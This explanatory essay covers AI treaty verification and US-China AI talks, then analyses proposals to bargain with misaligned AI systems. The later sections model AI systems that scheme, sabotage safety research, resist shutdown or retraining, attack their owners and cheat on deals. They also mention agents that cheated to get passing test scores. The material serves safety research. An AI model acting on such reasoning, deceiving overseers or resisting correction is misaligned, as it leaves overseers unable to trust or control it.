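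The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if a group changed jobs at once. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a few of them could test an unfamiliar method on ordinary computers without anyone noticing.

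### An atomic agency for AI

The closest existing model for an AI inspectorate is the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. It also has an arrangement for inspecting Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but China might object to Taiwan signing an agreement as a state.

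The comparison with the IAEA is limited because the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to it, while an AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest countries above all. The 1991 START treaty is a better precedent, since American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites in its first few years. But those inspectors were counting missiles, whereas an AI inspector also has to check what the chips are being used for, because a chip looks the same whether it is translating a novel or training a banned model.

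An AI agency would also need access to military data centres. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier to sign, but a rival would worry most about those sites.

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows that an agency can't force its way into a country that shuts it out. If a country refused access to an AI agency, governments would still have to decide how to respond, and they might have only weeks to do so.

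### Delay and concentrated power

Even if no one cheated, a treaty could arrive too late to be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. If the compute needed to train a given model fell 3× a year, after nine years a compute threshold set in the first draft would be almost 20,000 times too high.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages. This seems more realistic than waiting for governments to accept everything at once. But they also argue that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities, so the early stages would have to move faster than those problems grow.

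A long halt would also deprive people of some of the benefits of better AI. Gao Wen, who directs China's Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI, opposes slowing down for a similar reason. In remarks relayed by sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he said that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. The distinction is sensible, but developers can't reliably predict before training whether a model will be able to do either.

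The draft would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, though they don't want to depend on alignment research succeeding that quickly.

They expect critics to say that tracking chips and researchers will help authoritarian governments. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, the agreement would create new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't imminent.

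Other countries could also object that the United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned, possibly including the training code of a company in France or India. Logging and confidentiality rules might deter leaks, but those countries would still have to trust two governments with a strong interest in AI and long experience of spying.

### Chip controls as a bargaining asset

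US chip controls could help bring China into an agreement, because Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections or limits on training. The MIRI draft similarly makes access to chips a benefit of membership.

It isn't clear how much Beijing would give up for access to U.S. chips, since it has restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to sell. Access will also become less valuable as Chinese chips improve.

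China could keep any chips it received even if it later broke the agreement. Washington would take less risk by renting out computing power in monitored data centres, where it could cut off access, or by releasing chips in small batches as China passed inspections. Washington would also need the power to relax its own rules. A permanent ban on sales, which some versions of the AI Overwatch Act would impose, would leave the president with less to offer.

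So far, Washington has not used chip controls to get safety commitments. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that holding separate meetings on chip exports and AI could "help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Separating the two may make the AI talks easier, but it also removes the most valuable thing the United States could offer in them.

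The United States and China may be more likely to trade chips for minerals than for commitments on AI safety. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that they are still arguing about rare earth supplies.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, exchange methods for testing models and warn each other about serious incidents. By the American account, their presidents also agreed that people should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government had agreed to limit its training runs, its computing power or the capabilities of its models.

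Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start the talks. After their summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, and the Americans named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plans in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), an account of the same speech, states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

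The incident channel is the most practical of these promises, but both countries would have to prepare for it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that each would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents require a warning, and probably employ technical staff to handle them. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

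The Medicare breach shows why domestic reporting matters. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system instead, American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel until OpenAI recorded the intrusion 54 days later.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

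The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Washington also has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but clearer agreement that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

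For now, neither side could show that the other had broken the understanding, but it could still be useful if it leads officers on both sides to discuss where automated decisions are most dangerous.

Trump's position is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that he afterwards told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may be willing to make a limited deal with China while rejecting any global body. Such a deal could include a hotline and perhaps shared safety tests, but probably not MIRI's inspectors.

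Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China trails the United States but is near enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to keep racing. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their armed forces are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

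Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami. Its prime minister Andy Burnham wants wealthy countries to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report. One official compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham is likely to begin with private talks. He would need both the United States and China to approve.

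## Whether safety requires bargains with AI systems

The agreements described so far are all between people. Some researchers think people may also need agreements with AI systems, because a capable system with its own goals might resist control or quietly undermine it. In the off-switch game, a system accepts shutdown because it shares the human's goals. A bargain offers a system with different goals something it wants in return for cooperating.

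An AI system wouldn't have to be conscious to make a deal. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says the only prerequisite is that AI systems "act like they're able to make deals".

### Why each side might attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a detailed legal case for such agreements. They consider AI systems that meet three conditions:

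1. The system's aims conflict with people's.
2. It can predict what people will do and plan around it.
3. It is moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping control, but a fight would still be costly and risky for it.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If it spends computing power on its own aims, the owner loses money and has a good reason to retrain or delete it, with the police and courts on the owner's side. A deleted system can't achieve anything, so it has a reason to disable people first. Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which an attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it:

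| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

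The argument depends heavily on these payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to solve.

Threatening to punish the system wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose people could gain 5,000 by attacking, but instead let an obedient system have 1,500 and keep 3,500. That gives the system more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999, no division would work, because the system would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The right would also reduce people's own share,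 so the system would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

### How small trades could change the result

People and an AI system couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A system might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If either side broke the contract, a court could order it to pay damages.

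In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Trade also creates value, so people would have a selfish reason to keep respecting the AI system's rights.

Contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If the whole series of trades is worth V to each side, and p is the chance that the other side will trade peacefully, trading is better when

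pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which means p > 1,000/(V − 4,000). At V = 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure of the other. At 6,000 it has to be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 only about 17%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than an attack before it can survive much suspicion.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is still worth more. More frequent trades would make the discount between them smaller, but a system that expects its developer to replace it next month might never find trade worthwhile.

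Contracts also wouldn't restrain a system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their labour or resources. They aren't needed for a system that people can reliably control. For systems in between, property could be dangerous, because a system might use its earnings to become too powerful to restrain. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights it would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. This follows from the payoffs they assume, but if the danger is lower than those payoffs imply, granting property could create a new risk.

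They would reduce this risk by attaching duties to the rights. A system might have to record how it uses computing power, and the law might forbid it from improving itself without human oversight. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves or a broad right to privacy. Somebody would have to enforce these limits, so the contracts would add to technical control without replacing it.

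### Deals with systems too weak to win

A developer could try a narrower bargain without waiting for new laws. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) concerns AI systems that pretend to share their developer's aims while secretly pursuing their own. A schemer is "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

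Such a system has poor alternatives to a deal with people. Its developer will soon replace it with a stronger model, which might be able to take over but may have different aims. The early system can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet, but people can make the early system an offer now.

The developer would donate money to an independent foundation, whose trustees would have to further the AI system's interests. In return, the system would demonstrate how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. The system could direct the money to any harmless purpose, such as a charity or computing time to reflect on its own values. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the bargain.

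In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden expects most of the benefit of cooperation to come from the information AIs provide rather than their labour. If an AI confessed to being misaligned, its developer could learn that its alignment methods had failed and hold back the next, more dangerous model. But people would have to take the confession seriously, and Finnveden puts the chance of that at only about one in three.

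Shlegeris, posting as Buck (2025), in *Linkpost*, accepts that systems powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want this kind of deal.

### When a system should accept

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of gaining 100 by defying its operators, and gets nothing if it fails. Defiance is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. The operators offer it 10 for cooperating. If it believes the chance of receiving the 10 is q, cooperation is worth 10q on average, so it should accept only if q is above one half.

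More generally, if defiance succeeds with probability p and yields G, and the payment is R, the system should accept when

q > pG/R

Better control lowers p. If defiance had only a 1% chance of success, the system should accept the same offer if it thought the chance of being paid was above 10%. Better credibility raises q, so a smaller payment is enough. This table shows the payment that would make the system indifferent when defiance would yield 100, so the developer would have to offer slightly more:

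| Chance that defiance succeeds | 25% belief in payment | 50% belief | 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

From the top left, better control alone cuts the amount that must be promised from 40 to 4, better credibility alone cuts it to 12.5, and both together cut it to 1.25. But credibility can't make up for very weak control. If defiance had a 60% chance of success, a system that thought the promise had a 50% chance of being kept would have to be promised more than 120, which is more than it could gain by winning.

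Finnveden gives an example of how much doubt can reduce the value of an offer to an AI system. Suppose people offer a powerful system half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the system halves that chance because it can't trust its evidence, the offer is worth only 12.5% of all future resources to it. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but Finnveden is hesitant to offer so much.

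The calculation also assumes that a system can't defy its operators and still collect the payment. A dishonest system could agree to the deal, defy them in secret and claim the payment if the attempt failed. If it puts the chance of being paid at 80%, and a later investigation would expose a failed attempt with probability d, cheating is worth 5 + 0.95 × 8 × (1 − d), compared with 8 for honest cooperation. The investigation therefore has to expose more than about 61% of failed attempts to make honest cooperation the better choice.

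This is why Redwood Research wants to hold back most of the payment. If the developer keeps an old model's weights and records, future researchers may be able to use much better tools to examine what the model was trying to do. But a system that cares mainly about the near future would have little interest in a delayed payment.

### What the system wants

A developer can't decide what to offer an AI system without some idea of what the system values. It might want high scores, computing time or a say in how people use copies of it, all of which a developer could provide soon and without giving up much. It might also want something that nobody should give it, and no other offer would solve that problem.

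Unbounded aims are harder to satisfy. If people and AI systems were two united groups that each wanted as many resources as possible, every gain for one would be a loss for the other. Finnveden sees more hope for deals if AI systems have different aims and can't coordinate. A system that expects a rival AI to win might prefer a deal with people for a modest share of the resources, even if it would ideally take everything.

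He also makes a rough estimate of what an ambitious scheme could achieve, in which a leading company promises 10% of its equity to AI systems. He multiplies:

- a 15% chance that the promise makes a given system cooperate
- one half, because some other system might have cooperated anyway
- a fall of 17 percentage points in the risk of AI takeover if a system cooperates
- a 20% chance that AI systems are secretly misaligned in this way
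- 55%, because people might discover the misalignment without a deal

The result is a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points, though Finnveden warns against taking the figures at face value. Still, if an advocate of deals expects so little from such a large promise, deals look useful alongside control but not necessary for safety.

### Making the promise believable

An AI system would have good reasons to doubt an offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems during tests, and that developers have extensive control over what those systems see and believe. A developer could also learn a system's secrets in a negotiation and then restart the negotiation with a copy that remembered nothing.

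Developers can use false scenarios to learn how a system behaves, but doing so makes their genuine offers harder to believe. Finnveden finds it somewhat reassuring that a system developers can fool completely probably can't take over, while one that recognises fakes may also recognise a real promise. But a system between these extremes could be suspicious enough to reject honest offers and unable to confirm that they are honest.

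Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that a developer would include only in messages it guaranteed to be honest. A LessWrong reader objected that a single prankster could ruin the scheme, and the reply was that companies would filter the string out. Filtering would deal with pranksters, but the AI system would still have to trust the company.

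A company may also be unable to keep a long-term promise, because it could go bankrupt or lose control of its models. A promise from a foundation that already holds the money would be more credible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. That is a sensible place to start, although these deals may appeal most to systems that care mainly about the near future, which also pose less risk of takeover.

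The AI system must also be able to keep its side of a deal. A deal made in one conversation has no effect on other copies of the system unless they know about it. Redwood Research suggests training the system on documents describing the deal, but says it is unclear whether this would work.

### Paying for pretence

If developers pay systems that confess to being misaligned, a harmless system might also confess, either to get the payment or because it is imitating stories about such deals in its training data. Redwood Research would therefore generally pay only a system that was scheming and able to help. Finnveden suggests repeating the offer in very different words to see whether the system's choices are consistent. The offer would have to mention these tests, or some copies would accept what they thought was a firm promise and receive nothing.

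OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were trying to get a passing score, so a developer could offer similar agents a passing score in return for admitting that they had cheated. The developer would give up little by doing this, but if it then trained the model on those rewards, the model could learn to confess whether or not it had done anything wrong.

Payment can also favour more ruthless systems. Finnveden considers promising that any system that helps will be paid enough not to regret it. A ruthless system would need a larger payment than one that was already reluctant to hurt people, so the promise could encourage a system to make its aims more aggressive. He thinks future technology could probably detect such a change, but he hasn't settled on a rule that would treat the better-behaved system fairly.

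### What developers have promised

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it didn't commit to acting on those preferences. Keeping the weights matters for deals because nobody can examine or reward a model that no longer exists. It may do less to stop a model from resisting shutdown, since, as a reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* remarked, a system still can't carry out its task while it is in storage.

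Anthropic's promise applies whether or not a model cooperates, and it places no obligation on the model. A bargain would have to specify what the model must do and what it would lose by not doing it.

A one-sided promise can still make a later bargain more credible, because future models may learn from their training data whether the company kept the promise. They may also learn that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.
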